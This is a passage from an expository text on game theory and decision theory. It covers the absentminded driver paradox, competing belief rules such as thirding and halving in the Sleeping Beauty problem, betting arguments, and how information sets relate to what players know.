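Aumann and colleagues deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein quote them as saying that a driver at one exit "can determine the action only there". He does know, however, that he will reason the same way at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein had set out the same idea in their original paper under the name "modified multiself consistency", in which the driver treats himself at any other visit as a twin whose behaviour he can predict but not change.

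Suppose the twin continues with probability 2/3. The driver believes that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5.

- If he leaves, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5.
- If he continues from the first exit, his twin then leaves with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. His expected payoff is (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5.

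The two are equal, so he gains nothing by departing from the plan. No other probability makes them equal. If the twin continues with probability q, leaving is worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q), so the driver would rather continue for certain when q is below 2/3 and leave for certain when q is above 2/3.

This is also the planner's answer, because both calculations balance the same gain against the same loss. At the first exit, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than leaving, so a small increase in p helps there. At the second exit, continuing lowers the payoff by 3, but only a fraction p of trips get that far. The net effect is 4 − 3p − 3p = 4 − 6p, the slope that the planner sets to zero. The driver at an exit weights the gain and the loss by his beliefs, 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p). These are the planner's weights, 1 and p, divided by 1 + p, so the two sides balance at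 the same p. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal behavioural strategy passes this test in any one-player game.

The driver still values the same plan differently at different times, at 4/3 when he is at the bar and at 8/5 when he is at an exit. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) accepts that these evaluations are inconsistent over time but finds the danger that he will abandon the plan "only apparent". Aumann, Hart and Perry's companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), similarly concludes that the driver should do what he planned, even though the odds he would give on how the trip will end may change along the way.

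In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein grant that this view of control is possible and even plausible, but they see no reason to treat it as the only one. Aumann and his colleagues had said that the driver would need a "mysterious psychic process" to control his action at another exit. Piccione and Rubinstein respond that the driver knows he may soon face exactly the same situation again, and they ask what mysterious process would convince him that changing his mind now is a one-time event that doesn't indicate what he will do next time.

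The same choice arises in research on algorithms. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses causal decision theory to handle absentmindedness. This theory evaluates an action by its effects, not by what it reveals about the player. A causal reasoner at one exit cannot change what he did at an earlier one, so he treats that behaviour as fixed. The paper combines this approach with a suitable rule for beliefs.

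### Where that test is too weak or too strict

A plan can pass the one-exit test and still be bad. If the payoffs are 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 1 at the motel, always leaving and always continuing are both worth 1, while tossing a fair coin is worth only 3/4, the lowest value for any p. A driver who plans to toss the coin believes that he is at the first exit with probability 2/3. Leaving is then worth (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 2/3, and continuing is worth (2/3) × (1/2) + (1/3) × 1 = 2/3. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to change his plan. The plan passes the test because the slope of the planner's payoff is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

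If this driver could also control his choices at later exits, he would switch to always continuing, because that would be worth 1 to him wherever he was. Assuming such control would therefore help him, even though it leads the original driver into a mistake, and this makes the assumption harder to dismiss as a mere confusion.

The test is also too strict for a driver who cannot randomize. If he always leaves, he must be at the first exit, and he would rather continue because his twin will leave at the next one. If he always continues, he would rather leave, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. With only pure strategies available, nothing in this example is action-optimal, although the driver has a best plan at the bar. Wei Dai lists this among the drawbacks of action-optimality. Aumann and his colleagues did not find the pure case particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein think the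 example is most paradoxical there. They argue that a person is rational relative to the options he has, which may not include a random device.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, trace the paradox to how much control the driver has over his own behaviour. They side with Aumann and his colleagues and extend the test to games with several players. In one example, a policeman chasing the driver must wait either at the first exit or on the highway, while a camera covers the second exit. This game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, meaning that for any pair of such strategies, at least one player would gain by changing his own alone. If each player controls only one action at a time, however, every finite game has an equilibrium of the corresponding kind. They add that these equilibria are reasonable only to the extent that one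 accepts this view of control, and that they may be less relevant for players with more control over their future actions.

### Two agents in place of one driver

Gilboa objects to the driver's tree because a path in it passes through the same information set twice. He argues that modellers can and should draw decision problems without such paths, and that the paradox comes from failing to do so. His version replaces the driver with two agents who have the same interests. Chance decides, with equal probability, which of them acts at the first exit, and the other acts at the second if the trip gets that far. Neither agent knows whether he is first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given.

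If the agents continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected payoff is

½p₁(4 − 3p₂) + ½p₂(4 − 3p₁) = 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 3p₁p₂.

The first agent does better by continuing if p₂ is below 2/3 and by leaving if p₂ is above 2/3. The same holds for the second agent with p₁. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3 and the payoff is 4/3, as in the driver's best plan.

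The game also has equilibria in which the agents behave differently from each other. In one, one agent always leaves and the other always continues. The agent who leaves comes first half the time, for a payoff of 0, and second the other half, for a payoff of 4. The average payoff is 2, which Piccione and Rubinstein point out is impossible in the original problem.

The extra payoff comes from being able to plan a different action at each exit. The original driver could do this if one exit had a red lamp and the other a green one, with a coin toss deciding which colour comes first. The colour would tell him nothing about where he is, but he could plan at the bar to leave at red and continue at green, for an expected payoff of 2. The two agents' names in Gilboa's game serve the same purpose as the colours, so the game yields 4/3 only if the agents cannot agree beforehand on different roles.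 In the original tree, the single information set rules this out. Gilboa's version removes the double visit, but it needs the extra condition that the agents behave alike to recover the driver's answer.

Piccione and Rubinstein further object that assuming the agents cannot influence one another rules out from the start the possibility that the driver controls his action at a later exit. In their view, it is therefore no surprise that the paradox disappears. They also argue that the game fits "neither any physical description" of the trip nor any reasonable perception of it. They doubt that a driver would think of himself as one of two selves, equally likely to go first.

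Rapsch (2024) formalizes this idea in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, which develops a general theory of decisions under uncertainty. In this theory, a single random draw at the start selects one tree from a collection. For the driver, the draw determines which of two agents acts first, and each agent receives a private random signal that he can use to randomize his choice. Rapsch proves that this model is well-formed and has perfect recall and imperfect information.

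In this theory no path can enter the same information set twice. Rapsch calls this the "Heraclitus property", after the philosopher's remark about stepping into the same river twice. It holds because the theory represents a choice as the set of outcomes that remain possible. Continuing at the first exit leaves both home and the motel possible, but continuing at the second leaves only the motel, so the two cannot be the same choice. The original tree therefore has no counterpart in the theory, though Gilboa's version does.

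Rapsch separates absentmindedness, which the theory can describe, from Piccione and Rubinstein's particular model of it, and suggests that the paradoxical conclusions come from the model. A revised version of this work is a chapter of Rapsch's dissertation, *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025). The proof shows that Gilboa's version is coherent, but not that a driver with one set of instructions is the same thing as two agents with a set each. The payoff of 2 is a reason to think that he isn't.

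### Reconsidering only at the first exit

Under Halpern's rule, a single driver still chooses for both exits, but he reviews the plan only on his first visit to the information set. Whenever he reconsiders, his belief α that he is at the first exit is therefore 1, and the formula (7α − 3)/6α gives 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Halpern proves the same agreement between optimal and time-consistent plans for a class of games with what he calls "partial recall".

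They find the assumption hard to make sense of. The driver might infer from wanting to change the plan that he is at the first exit, since he would have changed it at the earliest opportunity. But then he should also draw inferences from not wanting to change it. Being satisfied with the plan doesn't rule out the second exit, because he would have been satisfied at the first exit too and driven on.

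The rule makes better sense as a fact about when the driver thinks. He may deliberate only once, at the first exit, and then act automatically on his decision. But then he can infer from the fact that he is deliberating that he is at the first exit. He would like to continue now and leave at the next exit, for a payoff of 4, and only the requirement that he use the same probability at both exits stops him. So he knows more than he should if the information set describes his knowledge, but the set still restricts his strategies. His decision at the first exit is therefore the same as the planner's decision at the bar, so he reaches the same answer.

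### What the tree settles and what it leaves out

On the structural reading, the driver chooses one number, p, to maximize the payoff 4p − 3p², and the best choice is 2/3. At an exit he only carries out the plan, so he has no second decision that could conflict with the first. Piccione and Rubinstein do not dispute this, and they call commitment to the best plan made beforehand "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

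To get from 2/3 to 1/3, one has to read the information set as describing a man thinking at an exit, and then add four assumptions that the tree does not contain. He forms a belief about which exit this is. He is free to choose again. His new choice will also bind him at the next exit. And he assumes that he followed the old plan at any earlier exit, even though the reasoning that now persuades him to change it would have persuaded him there too. The last two assumptions are hard to reconcile, because together they let his present reasoning determine what he does later but not what he did before. Aumann and his colleagues remove the conflict by dropping the assumption that his new choice binds him later.

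Their replacement test also involves behaviour that the game tree does not allow. A driver who considers changing his action only at this exit would be acting differently at two nodes of one information set, which uniformity forbids. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge this. Their version of the test requires identical randomization at both exits in the final answer, but lets the driver depart from it when he compares alternatives.

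Piccione and Rubinstein tried to sharpen the conflict with a variant in which the driver relies on a computer program. He runs it at each exit, and it calculates the rational probability of continuing. He can then type Y to act on the result, or N to erase the program and install one that continues with some fixed probability at this exit and any later one. If the output is 2/3, and he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, he expects to gain by typing N whenever the fixed probability is between 0 and 2/3. If it is 1/3, for example, he expects 9/5 from typing N and 8/5 from typing Y, as before. Yet it seems that a rational driver should always accept the output of a program for rational behaviour. Only an output of 4/9 would lead him to type Y whatever the fixed probability.

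But the prompt is an additional move, and it changes what the driver can achieve. Suppose the program's output is 2/3 and the fixed probability on offer is 1/3. A driver who decides at the bar to type N with probability 1/4 whenever he sees the prompt has an expected payoff of 11/8, which is more than 4/3. The installed program carries a decision from the first exit to the second, which his own memory cannot do. So once the tree includes the prompt, typing Y every time is no longer the best plan, and wanting to type N some of the time is consistent with good planning. The remembered change of plan in the match-nature game worked in much the same way.

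The answers 2/3 and 4/9 belong to drivers with different powers, so the paradox is not a contradiction within the theory. A modeller who states what the driver controls gets only one of the two answers. Aumann and his colleagues made a similar point when they complained that nobody had produced an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that this demand is unfair if a scenario only counts as explicit when its assumptions keep the driver's reasoning consistent, because no such scenario could display a paradox. They compared it to asking someone to produce a barber who shaves exactly the people who don't shave themselves, which is logically impossible.

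The remaining question is what a person should assume about his own decisions in situations that he cannot tell apart from this one. The question arises for the driver who cannot randomize. He controls only the exit in front of him and makes no mistake about his beliefs, yet he finds that leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. No plan available to him looks best at every exit where he might examine it, so he has to give up either the plan or the requirement that it look best whenever he checks.

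Wei Dai would give up the demand. He asks why Aumann and his colleagues did not simply have the driver remember or recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out. That is roughly the advice of updateless decision theory, which has an agent choose the policy that is best as judged from the outset and keep to it wherever he later finds himself. The theory gives the right answer whether or not the driver can use dice. The drawback, which Wei Dai concedes in the discussion under the post, is that the driver's probability of being at the first exit no longer affects his decision.

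Piccione and Rubinstein had considered something similar. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the person does. "Being at the second exit" is not such a state, because the driver can only be there if he continued at the first. They suggest that one might therefore refuse to maximize expected payoff over such beliefs. But they do not commit themselves to this or any other solution, and after reading all the replies they wrote that they were "still confused about its resolution".

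## What to believe about where you are

When the driver reconsidered his plan at an exit, he believed with probability 3/5 that it was the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein get this number from one rule for forming beliefs. They chose it over another rule that they also found reasonable, which would give 2/3. Both rules use the same tree and plan, so the tree doesn't determine which one to use.

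### Two rules for one information set

Piccione and Rubinstein compare the rules in a small game, their Example 5. Chance moves to L or R with probability 1/2 each. After L, the player acts once. After R, she acts once, then again if she continues. Her three decision nodes all belong to one information set, X. Suppose she plans to always continue.

Let p(h) be the probability, judged before play, that play passes through node h. Her beliefs are **consistent** with her plan if the probability she gives to being at h is

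μ(h) = p(h) / Σ p(h′),

where the sum covers every node h′ in X. If she played the game over and over, μ(h) would be the share of her visits to X that take place at h. In Example 5 each node has p = 1/2, so the sum is 3/2 and each node gets 1/3. The formula looks like Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, but there the denominator would be the probability of reaching X, which can't be more than 1. Here it is the average number of visits.

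**Z-consistency** starts from the end points of the tree. It takes the probability p(z) of each end point z and divides it equally among the n(z) visits to X on the way there. The belief in h is then

μ(h) = [Σ p(z)/n(z)] / P(X),

where the sum covers the end points that come after h, and P(X) is the probability that play reaches X at all. In Example 5, the node after L keeps its whole 1/2, while the two nodes after R share theirs and get 1/4 each.

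The driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, so he leaves at the first exit on one third of trips and reaches both exits on the rest. Z-consistency splits the 2/3 probability of reaching both exits equally between them, so his belief that he is at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If no path meets X twice, both formulas reduce to Bayes' rule, so they can disagree only about absentminded players.

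Piccione and Rubinstein also derive the 1/3 in Example 5 by treating time as uncertain. They list four instances, "L at time 1", "L at time 2", "R at time 1" and "R at time 2", and give each a probability of 1/4. When the player learns that she must act, she rules out "L at time 2", and the other three remain equally likely. This is ordinary updating, but the answer depends on giving the four instances equal probabilities at the start. Piccione and Rubinstein say only that these probabilities are compatible with the description of chance. It is not obvious what the probabilities measure, since the player knows what time it is before play.

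### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers know Example 5 as the Sleeping Beauty problem, as a footnote in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) points out. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" answer 1/3 and "halfers" answer 1/2. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) accordingly calls consistency "generalized thirding" and Z-consistency "generalized double halving".

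Elga argues for 1/3 without mentioning bets. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so the two tails wakings are equally likely. The researchers could also wait to toss the coin until after Monday's waking. If she learned that it was Monday, she would give heads a probability of 1/2, as for any fair coin not yet tossed. So a Monday waking with heads is as likely as a Monday waking with tails, which makes all three wakings equally likely.

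Halpern, in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, objects to the step about Monday. Beauty does not learn what day it is, and what she would believe if she learned it can differ from what she now believes on the supposition that it is Monday. A halfer with beliefs 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 gives heads a probability of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 on that supposition. But in a version Halpern describes, where the researchers sometimes tell her the day, a halfer who hears that it is Monday gives heads 1/2, as Elga requires. So a halfer can accept Elga's intuition about the coin and reject his conclusion, though Halpern grants that this doesn't show 1/3 to be wrong.

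An extreme case makes 1/3 look less natural. Suppose heads has probability 0.99 and leads to one waking, while tails has probability 0.01 and leads to 9,900 wakings. A thirder goes to bed 99% sure of heads and wakes up 99% sure of tails, although she knew all along that she would wake. Elga accepts such changes and takes them as counterexamples to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which someone who knows what she will rationally believe tomorrow should believe it today.

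Halpern adds that the problem can arise even if nobody forgets anything. Beauty could stay awake throughout, with no sense of time passing, for one round after heads and two after tails. She still would not know which of the three moments she was in.

### A bet at every visit

Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet to argue against Z-consistency. At each visit in Example 5, someone offers the player a bet that gains her $1.10 if she is at the node after L and loses her $1 otherwise. With Z-consistent beliefs, she values it at (1/2)($1.10) − (1/2)($1) = $0.05 and accepts. After L she accepts once and gains $1.10. After R she accepts twice and loses $2. These results are equally likely, so she loses $0.45 per game on average. A player who assigns probability 1/3 to each node values the bet at −$0.30 and declines. This is the correct average per visit, because the average game has 1.5 visits and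 1.5 × $0.30 = $0.45.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of money pump", though the player still wins half the time. Hitchcock's version, which Halpern reports, is a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Before going to sleep, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking she pays $10 for a ticket worth $20 if it landed heads. A halfer thinks each of these prices is fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and gains $10, and if it lands tails, she gains $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way.

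Both arguments assume that the bets count separately at each visit. Halpern drops that assumption and gets the opposite result. Beauty now pays $15 beforehand for a ticket worth $30 on heads. At each waking she can pay $20 for a ticket worth $30 on tails, but however often she agrees, she pays and collects only once. A thirder who thinks both prices fair also loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. She could avoid the loss by noticing that her two purchases after tails count as one, but a halfer could likewise avoid Hitchcock's loss by noticing that she will pay twice after tails. Each set of bets works only against someone who prices a ticket as though there were no other waking.

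Halpern also considers a bet that Beauty receives only once per experiment. The $1.10 deal would then earn $0.05 on average, and if Beauty knows the arrangement, she would accept it whether she is a halfer or a thirder, because she learns something from receiving the offer. The moments at which she receives it form a new information set, which every path meets exactly once, so both rules give heads a probability of 1/2 there.

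The argument also depends on how the player connects her current choice with her choices at other visits. Tewolde and colleagues pair each belief rule with a decision theory. A causal reasoner treats her actions at other visits as fixed. An evidential reasoner treats her current choice as a sign that she chooses the same way at every visit to the set. A halfer who reasons evidentially values accepting at (1/2)($1.10) − (1/2)($2) = −$0.45, exactly what the deal costs her, so she declines, and only the halfer who reasons causally accepts the losing deal.

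Thirders can make the opposite mistake. If the prize at L rises to $3, always accepting the bet earns $0.50 per game on average. An evidential thirder values the bet at (1/3)($3) − (2/3)($2) = −$0.33 and refuses, because she counts the second loss once in her beliefs and again in her reasoning about what she will do. The bet therefore tests beliefs and decision theory together, so it cannot by itself show that a belief is wrong.

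The driver's case has the same pattern. He keeps his best plan if he reasons causally and assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit. If he assigns 2/3 instead, leaving is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so he abandons the plan. An evidential driver with Z-consistent beliefs also keeps it, because he assumes that he uses the same probability at both exits and so maximizes the planner's own formula. This works even if he cannot randomize. If leaving here is a sign that he leaves wherever he is, then leaving is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every optimal plan passes the evidential test too. The evidential test is stricter, but it gets its results by going back to the planner's calculation, so the driver's belief about which exit he is at does not affect them.

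What bets can establish is limited, even for a causal reasoner. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) examines *de se* beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own place in the world. If the payoffs from different wakings add up, a causal thirder always maximizes her expected total, while a causal halfer sometimes does not. But the paper also describes a more complex game by Shaw, who argues that the thirder decides wrongly in it and the halfer decides correctly, whichever decision theory they use.

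Piccione and Rubinstein also assume that the player cares only about expected money. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, rejects this assumption for Beauty. He finds that thirders still avoid Dutch books, and halfers still do not, when they use a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run. So the case against halfers who bet at every waking doesn't depend on assuming that they maximize expected winnings.

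### Why the trip seems worth more once it has begun

The driver's best plan is worth 4/3 to him at the bar and 8/5 at an exit. Grove and Halpern call this the "expectation paradox" in a 1997 paper that Piccione and Rubinstein summarize. At the bar, the driver would accept 4/3 in place of the trip, but at an exit he would refuse it, although he always knew that he would come to one.

Grove and Halpern assign probabilities to pairs of an end point and an exit on the way to it. They compare two methods. One divides an end point's probability among its visits, as Z-consistency does. The other gives every visit the full probability, then scales the probabilities down to sum to 1, which produces the frequency beliefs. The probabilities for the driver's best plan are as follows.

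| Trip ends at | Driver is now at | Payoff | Divided among visits | Full weight to each visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | First exit | 0 | 3/9 | 3/15 |
| Home | First exit | 4 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Home | Second exit | 4 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Motel | First exit | 1 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel | Second exit | 1 | 2/9 | 4/15 |

If each trip's probability is divided among its visits, home has a total probability of 2/9 and the motel 4/9, just as at the bar, and the trip is worth 8/9 + 4/9 = 4/3. If each visit gets the trip's full probability instead, trips that reach both exits count twice. Because those are the trips with good endings, the value rises to 16/15 + 8/15 = 8/5.

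Restoring 4/3 creates a problem in the rows for the first exit. Those rows add up to 6/9, and the trip ends at that exit in 3/9. So a driver who supposes he is at the first exit must think he will leave with probability 1/2, although his dice give 1/3. A halfer has the same problem when she supposes it is Monday and gives heads a probability of 2/3. If each visit gets full weight instead, the driver's chance of leaving at the first exit is 3/9 = 1/3, which matches the dice. The driver can keep the odds he had at the bar for how the trip ends, or the odds set by the dice for what happens next, but not both.

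The value of 8/5 is also a poor guide when an offer is repeated at every exit. Suppose that someone will pay him 3/2 to give up the trip whenever he reaches one. If he compares this with 8/5, he refuses each time and averages 4/3, whereas he would get 3/2 by always accepting. The figure of 8/5 is correct for a single offer that he would accept at this visit but refuse at any other.

A belief that counts each visit separately is more useful when the gains from those visits add up. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by Aumann and colleagues, describes a passenger whose car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits that he can't tell apart. At the start, he thinks the car has a 1/4 chance of reaching the end of the highway; at an exit, he thinks it has a 1/3 chance. Someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car gets to the end. The ticket's expected profit is −$5 at the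 start and about $3.33 at an exit, and a passenger who buys one at every exit does gain $5 on average. Tickets bought at the first exit lose $5 on average, as they would at the start, but the gains on tickets bought at the second more than make up for this.

Aumann and colleagues add that such shifts do not require absentmindedness. In an example like theirs, a passenger is equally likely to pass only a church, only a bridge, or both, and he never remembers an earlier landmark. At the start, he gives "both" a probability of 1/3. He is certain to reach at least one landmark, and at either one he gives "both" a probability of 1/2. No path meets the same information set twice, so Z-consistency also gives 1/2. Dividing the probability among visits keeps the driver's probabilities from shifting, but it doesn't work for every forgetful player.

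### Being at a node and reaching it

When the driver assigns a number to the second exit, he may be estimating how likely it is that he is there now or how likely it is that his trip passes it. Piccione and Rubinstein's beliefs are estimates of the first kind, so they have to sum to 1 across the exits, because he can be at only one exit at a time.

Halpern and Pass use the probability of reaching a node, given that play reaches the information set. For the driver, this is 1 at the first exit and 2/3 at the second. The sum, 5/3, can exceed 1 because a single trip can reach both exits. Dividing each number by 5/3 gives the familiar 3/5 and 2/5.

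Halpern and Pass instead require the probabilities to sum to 1 over the **upper frontier** of the information set, which consists of the nodes that have no earlier node of the same set on the path leading to them. Play that reaches the set enters it at exactly one of these nodes. The driver's upper frontier is only the first exit. In Example 5, it contains the node after L and the first node after R, each reached with probability 1/2. The second node after R is also reached with probability 1/2 but is not counted in the sum. Without absentmindedness, the upper frontier is the whole set, so the requirement is the same as the usual one.

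Halpern and Pass calculate the value of a plan at an information set from the frontier onwards, so they count each end point once. For the driver that gives 1 × 4/3, the same as at the bar, so the expectation puzzle does not arise. Piccione and Rubinstein objected to Halpern's earlier rule, which also gave the first exit a probability of 1. Their objection holds if the 1 is the driver's belief about where he is, but not if it is the probability of reaching the first exit, since every trip passes it.

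### How far this matches the two readings

Reach probabilities suit the structural reading because anyone with the tree and the plan can calculate them before play, without considering what the driver will have in mind. The probability of being at an exit now suits the epistemic reading because it refers to a moment of actual play, which is the subject of Li and Wang's run-view. Halpern makes a similar distinction between runs and points, which are moments within a run. The description of the game gives the probabilities of runs, but a modeller has to add something to get the probabilities of points.

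An information set, read as a description of what the driver knows, shows which nodes he thinks possible but not how likely he thinks each one is. Thirders and halfers agree on which situations Beauty cannot tell apart, but they disagree on the probability that the coin landed heads. The number 3/5 also doesn't have to describe a belief. A clerk who counted cars arriving at each exit over many trips would find three fifths of the arrivals at the first exit, even if nobody in the cars had any beliefs.

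Players can also ask during the game which points play reaches. Suppose the driver, stopped at an exit, asks how likely it is that this trip includes the second one. Frequency beliefs give (3/5)(2/3) + (2/5)(1) = 4/5. Dividing the probabilities among visits gives 2/3, the same as at the bar. Beauty's question is of this kind, because she is already somewhere along a path when she asks which one it is. Halpern and Pass's 2/3 is the planner's answer, which suits their purpose of evaluating strategies that players choose before the game, but it isn't an answer to the driver's question at the exit.

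The two readings can conflict even when the belief rules agree. In the match-nature game, no path passes through {x3, x4} twice, so consistency and Z-consistency give the same beliefs there. But a player who switches plans at x1 and remembers doing so knows which node she is at, regardless of those beliefs.

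## Players with perfect memory who know more than the tree shows

Most puzzles about information sets involve players who forget. Li and Wang give three examples in which a player with perfect memory may know more than the game shows her at that moment: a hidden move, a card game, and a game where play can return to an earlier position.

### Working out a hidden move

In the small tree, player 1 picks a or b, and player 2 picks c or d without seeing player 1's choice. Li and Wang suppose that player 1 is rational and strictly prefers either outcome that can follow a to either outcome that can follow b. Player 2 knows this. The following payoffs fit these preferences.

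| Moves | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| a, then c | 3 | 1 |
| a, then d | 2 | 0 |
| b, then c | 1 | 0 |
| b, then d | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 gets at least 2 if he picks a and at most 1 if he picks b, so he picks a regardless of what he expects player 2 to do. Player 2 can work this out, so she concludes that she is at the node after a, picks c and gets 1. No referee has told her about his move, and her information set still contains both nodes. On the epistemic reading the set looks wrong, because she can tell where she is.

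Nothing is wrong on the structural reading. Player 2 has the same two pure strategies as before, and her reasoning only helps her choose between them. Knowing more gives her no reason to want a non-uniform strategy. If player 1 had picked b, player 2 would have reasoned the same way and still played c. In the match-nature game, by contrast, the player who remembered switching plans could play L at one node and R at the other.

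Player 2's inference is secure because player 1 prefers every outcome on the left to every outcome on the right. Suppose instead that he gets 3 from a and c, 1 from a and d, 2 from b and c, and 0 from b and d. He still does better with a if player 2 gives the same answer to both moves, since he gets 3 rather than 2 if she plays c, and 1 rather than 0 if she plays d. But if he feared that she could find out his move and would answer a with d and b with c, he would pick b. To infer that he picked a, she would now also need to know that he expects the same answer to both moves.

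Pacuit and Roy, in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, distinguish imperfect information about which moves players have made from strategic information about what the others will do. They add that such categories can overlap. They do here, because player 2's strategic information makes up for not seeing the move. Halpern notes that information sets cannot capture a player's beliefs about her opponent's strategy, or the idea that the opponent is rational. Li and Wang's formal model doesn't cover player 2's inference either, since they leave reasoning about rational opponents to future work.

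A defender of the structural reading can accept all this by using the tree to describe the rules and a separate model to describe the players' expectations. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) build such a model in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, specifying what each player observes and, separately, whose strategies she knows. In one of their examples, an agent cannot observe another agent's choice. She knows what he chose if she knows his strategy, but not otherwise, although she observes the same things in both cases.

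They also apply the model to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to build stacks of cards in order from 1 to 5, and the rules limit the hints they may give. Suppose Ann sees that Bob holds a 1 and that Carol, who plays after him, holds a 2. Ann tells Carol about the 2 and says nothing to Bob. If Bob knows that Ann would only do this when he has a 1, he infers that he has one and plays it. Carol can then play her 2, so Ann's one hint gets two cards played. This depends on a shared understanding that is not part of the rules. Bob must know Ann's strategy to make the inference, and Ann must know that he knows it to rely on him.

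### Certainty as a belief

Game theorists' standard reply to the hidden-move example is that a player can consider one node of her information set more likely than another. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) require an equilibrium to specify beliefs at every information set about how the game has gone, and strategies that are optimal given those beliefs. If player 1's strategy is to pick *a*, Bayes' rule assigns probability 1 to the node after *a*, and player 2 plays *c*. Her information set still has two nodes, and her strategy must prescribe the same behaviour at both.

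The reply also applies to a player who is only nearly certain. If player 1 picks b by mistake with probability ε, then c is worth 1 − ε to player 2 and d is worth ε, so she plays c if ε is below 1/2.

When the stakes are high, a player who is almost certain can still choose differently from one who is certain. Suppose that c gives player 2 a payoff of 1 after a and −1,000 after b, and that d gives her 0 in either case. If she assigns probability ε to b, her expected payoff from c is 1 − 1,001ε, so she should play d if she is 99.9% sure that player 1 picked a. If she assigned a probability of exactly 1 to a, she would play c however large the possible loss.

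Even a belief with probability 1 isn't knowledge, because it can be false. In the standard formal model, which *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out, a player can know something only if it is true. Player 2 may give the node after b a probability of zero, but the node is still in the tree, so player 1 can still move there.

Whether player 2 knows where she is therefore depends on which plays of the game the modeller counts as possible. If the modeller leaves out every play in which player 1 slips, only one node fits what player 2 knows, and her information set is wrong on the epistemic reading. If the modeller includes those plays, both nodes fit, though she gives one of them a probability of 1, and the set is correct on both readings. Li and Wang's example needs the stronger assumption that player 2 knows, rather than just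 believes, that player 1 is rational.

### When player 1 makes a mistake

Suppose player 1 does pick b. Player 2 notices nothing, plays c and gets 0. If she only believed that he had picked a, her belief was false, which the theory allows. Anyone who said she knew it has to take the claim back. Similarly, if Ann gives Carol the hint by mistake when Bob has no 1, Bob will confidently play the wrong card.

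In Sierra Miranda and Studer's model, what a player knows is guaranteed to be true only while play agrees with the strategies she knows. They define a player as knowing whatever holds in every situation she considers possible. Once player 1 departs from a strategy that player 2 knows, no situation counts as possible for her, so she "knows" every statement, including contradictions. But player 2 has seen nothing unusual and would go on thinking that player 1 picked a, so a model of belief describes her better.

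Player 2 can sometimes tell that player 1 has made a mistake. Suppose player 1 can also stop the game at once for a payoff of 4, instead of choosing a or b. A rational player 1 stops, so player 2 should never have to move. If she does have to move, she can no longer know that he is rational, because a rational player 1 would not have let the game reach either of her nodes. If she only believed he was rational, she can revise that belief, but Bayes' rule doesn't tell her how, because it would require dividing by a probability of zero.

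Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that in sequential equilibrium, such beliefs come from strategies that give every action some probability. The modeller lets the probabilities of mistakes shrink towards zero and finds the limit of the beliefs. If player 1 picks a by mistake with probability ε and b with probability ε², player 2's belief that he picked a approaches 1. If both mistakes have probability ε, her belief is 1/2. If a has probability ε² and b has probability ε, her belief approaches 0. The theory allows all three beliefs, so she may play c or d, even though player 1 would never prefer b to a.

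The answer changes if player 1 first decides whether to stop and then chooses between a and b as a separate move. Sequential equilibrium requires him to choose a at the second move. Choosing b would be another mistake, so player 2 must believe with probability 1 that he chose a. Her inference from his preferences depends on whether she still trusts his judgement after one mistake. This is a difficulty for equilibrium theory, but it concerns the beliefs at an information set, not which nodes belong in it.

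### A card from an earlier round

In many card games, the rules let a player see at least her own hand, whose turn it is, and the cards others have played in the current round. Suppose an opponent played the 3 of spades in an earlier round. Li and Wang point out that a player with perfect memory can rule out every position in which the opponent still holds it, although the information she now receives is the same whether he holds it or not.

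The reply about beliefs doesn't work here, as a small game shows. The opponent starts with the 3 and the king of spades, and both players know this. The player leads a card, and the opponent follows with one of his two cards, face up, choosing either with equal probability. In the next round, the player bets on which card he has left and gets 1 if she is right.

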